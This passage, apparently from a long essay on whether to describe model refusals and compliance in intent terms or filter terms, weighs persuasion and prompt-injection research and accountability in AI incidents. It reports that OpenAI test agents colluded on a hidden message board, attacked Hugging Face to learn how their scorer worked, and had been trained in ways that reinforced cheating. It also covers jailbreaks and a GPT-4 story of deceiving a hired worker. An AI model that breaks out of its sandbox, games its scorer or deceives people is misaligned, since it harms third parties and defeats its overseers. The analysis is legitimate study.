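| The customer misinformed the model | Yes, if the story is plausible | Meaning | Yes: it now treats the lamp as broken |
| Reasons moved the model | Only if they are good reasons | Meaning | Not the facts, but it sees grounds for an exception |
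| A different character was speaking | Usually not | Mostly meaning | Not the facts, but the speaker's priorities change |
| The input had an effect that no reason explains | No | Form | Usually not |

The table leaves out the classifier because the shop can check its records to see what the model wrote and whether the classifier let it through.

A model asked why it complied may make up a justification afterwards, so its activations can provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harm and refusal separately, also studied inputs that had got three small models to comply with harmful requests. In some cases, the model's activations now marked the request as harmless, roughly as we would expect if the input had deceived it. In others, the activations still marked the request as harmful and only the signal to refuse had weakened, so the input hadn't misled the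 model about the harm. This measure alone can't show whether a model was deceived, because a quirk of the input's form might also disturb the model's judgement of harm.

### What the persuasion study supports

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) found that classic principles of persuasion raised three models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. This seems at first to favour the intent framing.

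Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why models give way to social pressure, but they think the most plausible explanation is that models imitate human patterns in text. In people's writing, a social cue often comes before someone agrees to something, as when someone receives a favour and then returns it. Models seem to learn these patterns along with the language. Post-training then rewards polite and cooperative replies, which may also teach a model to give way as people do. Meincke and colleagues call this "parahuman" psychology, and they don't think it requires subjective experience or understanding.

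If they are right, the filter framing leaves out an important factor, the influence of social cues. A filter that detected only dangerous content would not be expected to respond to those cues, yet all three models did, each from a different developer.

But the results don't establish the intent framing either. Someone who returns a favour usually remembers it and feels obliged. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that models "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience". A model might produce the agreement that usually follows a favour without anything that works like a sense of obligation, much as it can write a convincing letter of condolence without missing anyone. Or it might represent an obligation and act on it. The study scored only replies, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

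Other details make it hard to say that users simply talked the models into complying. The models complied with over a third of the comparison requests, which lacked the persuasion, so about two-thirds of the compliance in the persuasion condition would probably have happened anyway. The size of the effect also depended substantially on how the researchers worded each principle, which suggests that form mattered as well as meaning. The models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt in their reasoning. People tend to become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic, but reasoning did not remove the effect overall in these models.

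Meincke and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is "sociological, not technical". This contrast seems too sharp, because a social cue can exploit a weakness in weights that a developer can retrain. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the effects were much weaker than in the team's earlier study of older models. That might mean developers have already reduced the vulnerability somewhat, although the earlier study also used an easier request.

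### The argument from context

People fall for scams too, but they resist most of them. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, attributes this to a layered sense of context. A worker at a drive-through restaurant won't hand over the money in the till just because a customer asks for it. Instincts about risk, experience of whom to trust, and knowledge of the job's procedures help the worker judge who is asking and what is normal in that role. People also have what the essay calls an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and think when something feels wrong.

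They argue that models lack these defences and reduce all the layers of context to similarity between texts. But they also call models "gullible" and "naive", which is a different claim, because a gullible person has a picture of the situation and lets other people change it too easily. A system that only compares texts has no such picture, so it can't be fooled.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a more consistent case that there is nobody to fool. In an SQL injection, an attacker gets a database to run data as a command. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep the two apart. He argues that a language model can't, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security,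 a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges gets to act on their behalf. Ordinary software can be a confused deputy, so the term doesn't imply that the program believed anything.

A model can learn to make this distinction, though David C is right that nothing in its design guarantees it. A shop assistant, too, hears lies and truths through the same ears and has to work out which is which. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces training data that teaches models to prioritise instructions from the most trusted sources. A learned ranking can fail on unfamiliar input, whereas a properly built database query doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A model that follows a planted instruction because it takes it for the user's has mistaken who is speaking, which is close to being deceived, but a model that follows every instruction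 it reads, whoever wrote it, has not made that mistake.

Some apparent gullibility may also come from missing information. The essay on Schneier on Security mentions a scammer who telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and convinced managers to strip-search employees. Those managers presumably had ordinary instincts and job training, but they couldn't see who was calling. A chatbot that only reads text is always in roughly this position. As the essay points out, it may not even be able to distinguish really serving customers from answering a hypothetical question.

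More information wouldn't fix everything, though. Schneier and Raghavan pass on a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. Nobody had lied about the number, and a person would have laughed at the order without knowing anything more about the customer.

The interruption reflex may be easier to supply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI says that its updated browser agent catches a planted instruction it previously followed, and asks the user how to proceed. This is a single example from the company that sells the agent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models don't use context. Schneier and Raghavan's argument works better as a description of a gullible agent, if "agent" means only something that keeps a rough picture of its situation and acts on it.

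### Different faults, different repairs

The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with social engineering. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and people can learn to be more careful, but the weakness of language models is technical and OpenAI has to fix it. Training a shop's customers won't make its chatbot less vulnerable to prompt injection. But "technical" covers several different faults, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

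If customers have given the model false information, it needs more context, such as delivery records or a photograph of the lamp. Training it to refuse more claims would be a poor substitute. Suppose 1,000 customers report broken lamps and 20 of them are lying. If the model can't tell which ones are lying and the shop trains it to refuse a tenth of all claims, it will on average refuse 98 honest customers to stop 2 liars.

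If bad reasons persuaded the model, it needs better judgement about which reasons justify an exception. Delivery records won't help, because it already had the information that the lamp was intact. If the replies drifted into an indulgent character, the developer has to make the careful clerk keep its priorities throughout a long conversation. Explaining the refund rule again might do little for a character that knows the rule but doesn't care about it.

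If a model approves a message because of a quirk in the message's form, it needs broader training, with enough variety that its approval comes to depend on what a message means. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, such as the wording that caused the trouble, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways.

If the classifier missed something it should have caught, the shop needs a better classifier, which can be worth having even when the model is also at fault. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a separate program that screens requests, on harmful requests that their models had answered. It flagged 45.5% of them for Llama 2, 37.3% for Llama 3 and 59.4% for Qwen2. Their own harmfulness score, computed from the model's activations, did better for both Llama models and slightly worse for Qwen2. A classifier that uses the model's activations may therefore catch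 some harmful requests that a separate program misses.

Some protections work whether a model was persuaded, deceived or bypassed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also uses the example of customer service, where a company expects some customers to mislead its staff and so limits the refunds staff can give. OpenAI recommends similar limits for AI agents, because recognising a malicious input can be as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. When an attack does convince the model to send out information from a conversation, a separate check is meant to block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it. David C relays a stricter rule, that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger.

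These limits apply to what a system can do, such as paying out money or sending data, and are much less useful when the harm is in the text itself. A shop can cap a mistaken refund at £30, but no similar cap can limit the harm from a phishing email that the model has given to a user. Unless a classifier stops the email first, the developer has to find out why the model wrote it.

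## Who is answerable when "the model agreed"

Finding out why a model did something harmful doesn't settle who should answer for it. If a shop's chatbot pays a false refund claim, the fault might be with the customer who lied, the developer who trained the model, or the shop that let a chatbot handle refunds. Someone who says "the chatbot agreed to the refund" leaves out all three.

Some critics of the intent framing consider this its most serious fault. Their argument goes roughly like this:

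1. When people read about some harm, they take the subject of the sentence to be responsible for it.
2. The intent framing makes the model the subject.
3. A model can't answer for anything.
4. So the intent framing draws attention away from the people and companies who can.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, makes this argument about laws and government contracts. The phrase "AI makes a decision", for example, blurs the difference between a program producing an output and someone deciding to use it. If a program scores benefit claims and an agency rejects every claim that scores below 40, the agency chose that cut-off, not the program. Brookings would therefore keep "decide" for what people and institutions do, and write that systems score, rank or classify. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could name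 the contractor that uses a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it has to meet. That wording is clumsier, but someone whom the program wrongly matches would know where to complain.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to the same habit in journalism and everyday speech. They think phrases like "the model creates realistic video" obscure the people who build and use the system, and they recommend describing what people use it to do. "The model agreed to write the phishing email" would then become "someone used the model to write a phishing email". The new sentence mentions the user but still not the developer. It also doesn't show whether the model complied at once or declined 49 times first.

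The third premise seems right. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that until recently anything that could give reasons for its actions could also answer for them, so nobody had to separate the two abilities. A language model can give reasons, but as one reader replied, it can't make amends or pay a penalty, and nobody can rely on its testimony. This doesn't depend on whether the model has preferences. A company has no feelings, but it can answer for what it does because a court can take its money and question its officers.

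The first premise is the weakest. Most people who hear "The dog bit the postman" will ask whose dog it was, even though the dog is the subject of the sentence. Neither Brookings nor Bender and Inie describe an experiment in which readers blamed a developer less because the model was the subject. Two incidents in 2026 do give some idea of what the wording can hide.

### An apology that nobody made

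In January 2026, a scandal broke over people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how major news outlets reported, several days later, that xAI was taking action. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". CNBC reported that Grok was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards, and a Guardian subheading said that xAI was working to improve its systems.

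xAI hadn't said anything of the sort. When Reuters asked for comment, the company's press office sent back "legacy media lies", its stock reply to almost any question. The apology came from Grok's account on X, after a user had asked the chatbot for a "heartfelt apology". Grok duly produced one, which expressed deep regret, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and promised that xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok had no way to investigate what had happened. Reuters apparently mistook the post for a company statement, and other outlets adapted the story before Reuters amended it.

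This supports the argument fairly well. The headlines gave readers the false impression that someone had taken responsibility. Parker Molloy, the writer who collected them, called this kind of framing a gift to companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures. An apology normally matters partly because other people can hold the speaker to it. xAI had promised nothing, and nobody could hold Grok to a promise about what xAI would do.

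But the choice of grammatical subject explains only part of the error. The Guardian's subheading made xAI the subject and was just as wrong as Newsweek's headline. The journalists' basic mistake was about who had spoken, and a hoax press release might have fooled them in the same way.

Ball also describes a lawsuit in which treating a model as a speaker did nothing to protect its developer. The publishers Hachette and Cengage accuse Google of infringing copyright when it trained Gemini. Their complaint cites a statement by Gemini that its training data included a particular novel. Ball objects that Gemini couldn't know this. The statement is poor evidence, since a model can write such a sentence whether or not it is true. But the lawyers treated Gemini as a witness in order to make Google pay.

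### Did OpenAI's agents "go rogue"?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a very difficult test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet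 access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Much of the early coverage focused on the agents. The broadcaster ABC7, for instance, reported that OpenAI said its technology had "acted on its own". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that this framing deflects some of the criticism from the company, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel summed up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

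OpenAI's first statement partly supports this, although it doesn't use the word "rogue". OpenAI (2026) used active verbs for the models, which "inferred" where the answers might be, "searched" for a way in and went to "extreme lengths". It wrote that the safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", without saying who made that decision. But elsewhere in the statement it wrote that "we" run this test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. In its fuller account in August, OpenAI was more direct, writing that "we did not extend" its usual safeguards to all internal tests and that the incident should never have occurred.

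OpenAI's later measurements also support Cools's point about safeguards. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and written instructions. This makes the decision to run the original evaluation without those protections look worse, even though it reflects well on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is weaker evidence of what it could have detected in July, because it had since used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour.

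Cools's other claim, that the system "followed specific instructions", is harder to defend. The prompts did ask for advanced hacking, but only against the test's own targets. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Others came across the message board and declined to take part, and one reasoned that what it saw was "clearly unethical". The safeguards were reduced for all of these agents, so the decision to reduce them can't fully explain why some attacked and some didn't.

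Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, thought the autonomy was the important part. He compared the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the room for the weekend, and coming back to find the student gone. Whoever set this up made a poor decision, but one would still want to know how the student got out and why they went where they did.

Asking what the agents were trying to do can also lead back to the developer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" were behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. OpenAI's account partly answers this for the present incident. One factor was the persistence on impossible tasks that Cheung described. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks,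 and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced complex cheating. "The agents were determined to cheat" is a reasonable description of this, and it raises the question of who trained them to be that way.

Descriptions of what agents knew can still be wrong, and can make what happened sound innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's transcripts show that many agents knew more than that. This was a factual error about the agents, so METR could correct it by reading their reasoning. A ban on writing about what agents know would have made the error harder to correct.

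OpenAI's limits on METR's investigation may have hidden more than any choice of verb. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine, and METR lists the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process as out of scope. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about what the agents did, and the public has to rely on OpenAI for much of what its staff missed. Readers can evidently treat the agents as making choices and still blame the company. Under the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter aimed their criticism "entirely at OpenAI" for the terms of access, and another asked for the name of an agent that had declined to join in, so that people could honour it.

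Other writers made the company the subject. Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company failed to act on those signs. Willison (2026) names OpenAI as the attacker in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, although "accidental" is also a claim about the company's intent.

### "The guardrails were bypassed"

The intent framing makes the model the subject. The filter framing avoids this, but "the guardrails were bypassed" doesn't mention anyone. It leaves out who built the guardrails, who decided they were good enough and who released the product. The only person it implies is whoever bypassed them, usually the user, who can end up with all the blame.

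In the Grok apology, for example, "a failure in safeguards" sounds like a mechanical fault and leaves out xAI's decisions about which images Grok should refuse to produce and about releasing it in that state. Users who asked for sexualised images of girls are to blame for asking, but that doesn't reduce xAI's responsibility for a product that supplied them. And where a model has no barrier to get past, as with Gemini 3 Pro's arguments for extreme positions, saying that the user bypassed one is a false accusation.

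Government officials and companies use the filter framing too, as they did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Lawfare explains that it was the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart, but with stricter guardrails. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon then gave officials a report on how its researchers had jailbroken Fable and reached capabilities that could threaten national security. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut off both for all customers to comply.

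In public, both sides talked about barriers, though the fear could also be described as one that someone might coax the models into helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the government's concern to be a method of "bypassing, or 'jailbreaking'" the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser, that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable's guardrails. Sacks also called it reasonable to ask Anthropic for help with "fixing the jailbreak issue" (quoted in Reece, 2026). When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos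 but major questions remain*), but he didn't say who had put them there.

This wording did little to hide who was responsible, because everyone involved also referred to people. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote "we" when it described how it had designed the safeguards and why it stood by them. In his original letter, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told Amodei "you must submit an application" before exporting either model, but gave no reason for the restrictions.

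The word "bypass" implies that the model did something its developer meant to prevent, and not everyone agreed that it had. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. In her view, the model had done what it was intended to do. If she is right, Amazon's researchers hadn't bypassed anything, and the dispute was about whether Anthropic should have released a model with those abilities. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement of 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models.

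### What owners and employers answer for

Defenders of the intent framing can reply that describing something as an agent doesn't excuse anyone else. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong and the employee chose what to do. A dog's owner can also be liable for a bite without anyone describing the dog as a mechanism. On this view, "the model agreed to write the phishing email" no more excuses the developer than "our clerk agreed to it" would excuse a bank.

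The comparison isn't perfect, because the clerk can apologise, repay the money or lose the job, and a model can't. Any blame the clerk would have carried therefore has to go to a person or a company, or to nobody. That makes it more important to mention the people involved, but it doesn't make it wrong to say that the model agreed.

Unlike "agreed", "went rogue" implies that the agent was acting outside its role. Employers can often escape liability for an employee who was pursuing their own purposes, so a company has an obvious reason to describe an agent this way. Cools and Klingebiel's complaint is therefore much stronger against "rogue" than against intent words in general. Even "rogue" doesn't always work as an excuse, since regulators can still punish a bank for failing to supervise a rogue trader.

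Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was being "completely reckless" by reducing the guardrails, running the models in badly isolated environments and not watching them closely enough to stop them. All of this could be true whether or not the agents intended anything. He also noted that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because the offence is to hack a website *knowingly*, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A court can't convict the agents either. For harms like this, a standard based on carelessness may be more useful than one based on intent, because it depends only on what the company should have done.

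A writer can usually avoid the problem by mentioning everyone involved. Newsweek's headline, "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", could have been:

> Grok Made Sexual Images of Girls at Users' Request; xAI Dismisses Questions

This is only one word longer. The users asked for the images, the system made them, and the company dismissed the press. Grok is still the subject of a verb, but readers wouldn't conclude that it acted alone or that anyone had apologised. The first line of the article could add that xAI built Grok and released it with safeguards that allowed such requests. It shouldn't repeat the date or the girls' ages from Grok's post unless a reporter has confirmed them, because nobody at xAI has vouched for anything in the post.

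## Does the human vocabulary mislead or help?

Rewording a headline doesn't settle whether writers should use words like "refuses", "agrees" and "willing" for language models at all. Computer scientists were already arguing over such words in 1976, when Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs hopeful names, which he called wishful mnemonics. Bender and Inie quote his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher has assumed what he still has to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

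One can test the word "refusal" by replacing it with a neutral label, such as "R17". A researcher can show that R17 replies mostly come after harmful requests, often open with "I can't help with that" and become more common during post-training. She can't yet conclude that the model objected to anything. "Refusal" is harmless as another name for R17, and misleads only when someone treats the objection as already proven.

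"Agrees" implies that the model has understood the request and committed itself to fulfilling it. A builder who agrees to mend a roof has done both, so the customer can complain if he never turns up. But a model that begins "Sure, here is the email" and then declines halfway through hasn't broken a promise. "Willing" suggests that the system could also have been unwilling, which makes some sense for a chatbot that declines other requests but none for a photocopier.

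Software also uses wishful names. Anthropic's stop reason "refusal", for example, is also used when a classifier does the blocking. Terms from the filter framing can be wishful too. Calling a sentence in a prompt a "guardrail" assumes that it will work, and a "safety filter" might let through most of what it should stop.

McDermott considered his researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so a researcher can justify a name with evidence. Gilg and colleagues called a direction in a model's activations the preference vector, and they showed that altering it changed the model's choices. That result would be just as interesting if they had given the direction an arbitrary label such as G0034.

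### Human terms in research papers

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people. Instead of counting words from a list, they adapted an existing score. It hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a small language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

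A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

Here P(he) is the probability RoBERTa assigns to "he", and so on. Suppose that for the sentence "The model refuses to discuss politics", RoBERTa assigns "he" and "she" a combined 60% and "it" 20%. Then A is log 3, about 1.1, and any score above zero counts as human-like. "The model has 7 billion weights" would presumably score far below zero. Ibrahim and Cheng call an abstract anthropomorphic if at least one sentence in it scores above zero.

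They applied this to 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model. The anthropomorphic share rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from just over 40% to 48% for papers about language models. The paper's chart of this trend stops at 30%, so the levels are less certain than the rise. In an older collection of papers on language processing, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, were among the most anthropomorphic.

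The score doesn't separate careless sentences from accurate ones. "The model wrote a reply and then corrected it" might well count as human-like but might also be true. Systems now do many things that only people used to do, so some of the increase probably reflects changes in the systems themselves. A single human-like sentence is also enough to put a paper that says a model "refuses" some requests in the same category as one that says a model suffers.

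Ibrahim and Cheng care less about the words than about the assumptions they think come with them. They list five: that human-like methods are the best way to train a model, that a safe model has to reason about human values, that tests for people are good tests for models, that human-like behaviour should be judged for intention and fault as a person's would be, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person. Some of their examples have little to do with minds. For example, an engineer could prefer to split text into word-like pieces instead of raw bytes without thinking that a model resembles a person.

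A developer who rejects the assumption about values could approach refusals by writing a specification for the system's role, such as assistant or teacher, and borrowing from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps a machine's output within set bounds. The developer would then measure how often replies go outside the bounds instead of asking whether the model disapproves of fraud. OpenAI's score for whether Astra's replies stay within policy is already somewhat similar.

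The assumption about intentions can limit which remedies researchers consider. If they call a model's habit of flattering people "sycophancy", they may try to correct it as they would in a person, with prompts about independence and self-assertion. Ibrahim and Cheng also consider some safety tests circular, because developers train a model to express human-like feelings and evaluators then look for discomfort or hesitation in its replies as a sign of what is going on inside it.

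The paper acknowledges that thinking of models as people helped researchers develop instruction-tuning, which trains models on written instructions, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps. It argues that the field should use both this approach and ones that don't treat models as people. This conclusion is milder than the paper's title suggests, and easier to defend.

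According to an IBM newsletter (2026), Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years and found that 57% assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study those traits, 77% concluded that the models have them. IBM takes this as a sign that experimenters find what they have assumed.

That may be right, but the 77% doesn't show it. If models do have some of these traits, most studies ought to find them, just as most studies of whether dogs can smell drugs would come out positive. Comparing papers that assumed a trait with papers that didn't would be more informative. If 90% of those that assumed it found it, against 40% of the others, that would suggest the assumption was influencing the results. "Human-like traits" could also cover anything from making typical human mistakes to being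 conscious.

To illustrate his point, De Wynter built logic gates in the scenario editor of *Age of Empires II*, a decades-old strategy game, with a goat on grass standing for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. He then described the goats the way papers describe AI, saying that they cooperate, pass on information and seem "agentic". This description sounds ridiculous, although computers that run language models are also made of logic gates.

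But much of the absurdity comes from talking about the goats rather than the program they run. If a large enough herd ran a chess program, which is possible in principle, an opponent would predict its moves best by assuming that the program was protecting its king, though it would be silly to say that any goat wanted to protect the king. Likewise, a company can want to expand into Brazil even if none of its clerks do. The goats are a better argument against saying that a model has feelings, since few people can believe that moving goats around in the right order would produce pain.

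### What readers take away

None of this shows how the words affect readers. A study led by researchers at Iowa State University found less human vocabulary in the news than they expected, according to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026). The researchers searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". The most common verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, or about once in every 30 million words. The most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows", which appeared 32 times.

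Many of those cases weren't anthropomorphic either. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" means that people have to train it. Only some cases, such as "AI needs to understand the real world", implied human qualities. The researchers concluded that anthropomorphism comes in degrees.

The Iowa State study is reassuring about "knows" but offers little evidence about refusals. "Refuses", "agrees" and "apologises" describe what someone says or does, so a search for mental verbs would probably miss them, and a search for "AI" and "ChatGPT" would miss Newsweek's headline about Grok. The study also came out in November 2025, before most of the incidents that got journalists writing about what agents wanted. It doesn't show that journalists are more careful than scientists either, because Ibrahim and Cheng scored whole sentences, while the Iowa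 State group counted particular verbs.

A rare phrase can still do harm if readers remember it. The Iowa State group leaves that question to future research. Labels may change what people expect. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "machine learning" or "decision support systems". But that research concerns the name of a technology, and a verb like "agreed" might work differently.

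An experimenter could test this by describing the same incident to two groups of readers. One group would read that a chatbot "agreed to write" a phishing email and the other that it "produced" one, with every other detail the same. The experimenter would then ask both groups who was to blame, whether the chatbot would do it again and whether it felt anything. All three questions would be important because the wording could make readers believe the chatbot has feelings without changing whom they blame.

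Critics of the human vocabulary expect it to cause different mistakes. The Iowa State researchers worry that human words make a tool sound more capable than it is, which could lead people to rely on it too much. Davis (2026) argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that these words can exaggerate the threat. One person could make both mistakes, by trusting a chatbot with a tax return and fearing that it will take over the world. But a critic who expects the same words to cause both should explain when each is likely.

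The best-documented cases of misled audiences involve more than the choice of a verb. In the episode Ball described, journalists mistook Grok's apology for xAI's. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses another case, a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television in 2024. In his version, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 couldn't solve them, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people, and asked a worker there to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had a vision impairment. Harari concluded that GPT-4 could manipulate people. One of the hosts called the example terrifying, and the audience gasped when Harari told it on another show.

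Quanta calls the story "wildly misleading" and consults the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the group that ran the experiment. Harari's version doesn't mention that group. In it, unnamed testers at OpenAI set a puzzle and GPT-4 takes every step after that, so a listener will assume that it thought of hiring someone and found the website unaided. The story is much more alarming if it did. Changing "told the worker" to "generated a message to the worker" wouldn't help, because the listener still wouldn't know what the researchers had contributed.

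### Does it predict better?

Defenders of the human vocabulary mostly argue that it works. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) says that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for programs that recombine text without understanding it. His main example is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents worked on tasks that benefited only the group. Some gave up their own runs for the group, a hierarchy of planners and executors emerged, and some agents argued or refused to cooperate. He writes that someone who thinks of agents as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each of these behaviours, while the human-like view "explains everything out of the box".

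He doesn't claim that the agents have feelings, and he acknowledges that he is taking Dennett's intentional stance. He writes that saying the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king explains a move better than saying it is "multiplying floating-point numbers".

The human-like view can explain any outcome, which is a weakness as well as a strength. People sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so the view fits both the agents that joined the attack and those that stayed out. It would also have fitted a swarm that split into rival gangs. Goedecke says the human-like view arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, but he picked that example after the event.

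Other results are better evidence for him. Someone who thought of models as human-like could have predicted Meincke and colleagues' result about persuasion. But thinking of models this way also leads to bad predictions. No human colleague would work out that 3 + 5 is 8, deny it and then correct herself, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

The two views can also lead to different predictions about refusals. Suppose a bank asks a chatbot for a staff poster full of alarming phrases from real phishing emails. A man asks the same chatbot for a friendly note about a change of bank details, and mentions that he wants to trick his neighbour's tenants into paying him their rent. Someone who believes the chatbot doesn't want to help with fraud will expect it to make the poster and decline the note, while someone who believes it refuses whatever sounds like the harmful requests in its training will expect something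 closer to the reverse. A tester can check these predictions by sending each request a few hundred times.

The answer probably depends on the model. Campbell and colleagues' models often refused to help students who were defending a network, which favours the second forecaster. Some models' near-perfect scores on both the harmless and the harmful lookalikes in XSTest favour the first. So "it doesn't want to help with fraud" could describe one chatbot well and another poorly.

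Goedecke also responds to people who say that a stochastic parrot trained on human writing would naturally act like a human. He thinks they already agree with him without noticing. This is fair, but if the parrot view and the human-like view now predict the same behaviour, he can't use successful predictions to show which is true.

### When the mechanical version is a guess

In practice, nobody can replace "the model refused" with a full account of the calculation, which involves billions of weights. Writers who avoid human words therefore use a short mechanical description, which can also be wrong.

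Pattison and colleagues wrote that a model makes a "moral error" when it refuses to help people get around unjust rules, because it treats all rules as equally deserving of obedience. A web page that audits their paper for metaphors instead describes the system as "executing a blunt classification policy" that sends every request with "rule-evasion keywords" to a standard refusal, regardless of context. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the audit from detailed instructions, and the page carries a warning to read it critically, so it is only an example of this style of description.

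The keyword paraphrase sounds more scientific than "moral error", but nobody measured it. Pattison and colleagues studied only the models' replies and didn't test for keywords. Their results count against the paraphrase, because the models helped people evade bad rules much more often than fair ones, which a system that ignored context wouldn't have done. The audit itself quotes the finding that the models often discussed whether a bad rule deserved to be obeyed, which would be hard to do without processing the context.

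Another of the audit's paraphrases is that the model's "final token-generation layer" is biased toward refusals. Supporting a claim about a specific part of the network would require activation measurements like those Zhao and colleagues made. The audit also removes motives from its description of the model but attributes some to the companies, whose executives it describes as "prioritizing corporate liability avoidance". They may well have done that, but the audited paper contains no evidence about it.

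A safer paraphrase would be "the models declined most requests to get around a bad rule, often after discussing whether the rule was fair". It mentions no moral failing or mechanism, and anyone with the transcripts can check it. It keeps two verbs normally used for people, "declined" and "discussing", but removing them probably wouldn't help the reader.

### Civilizations

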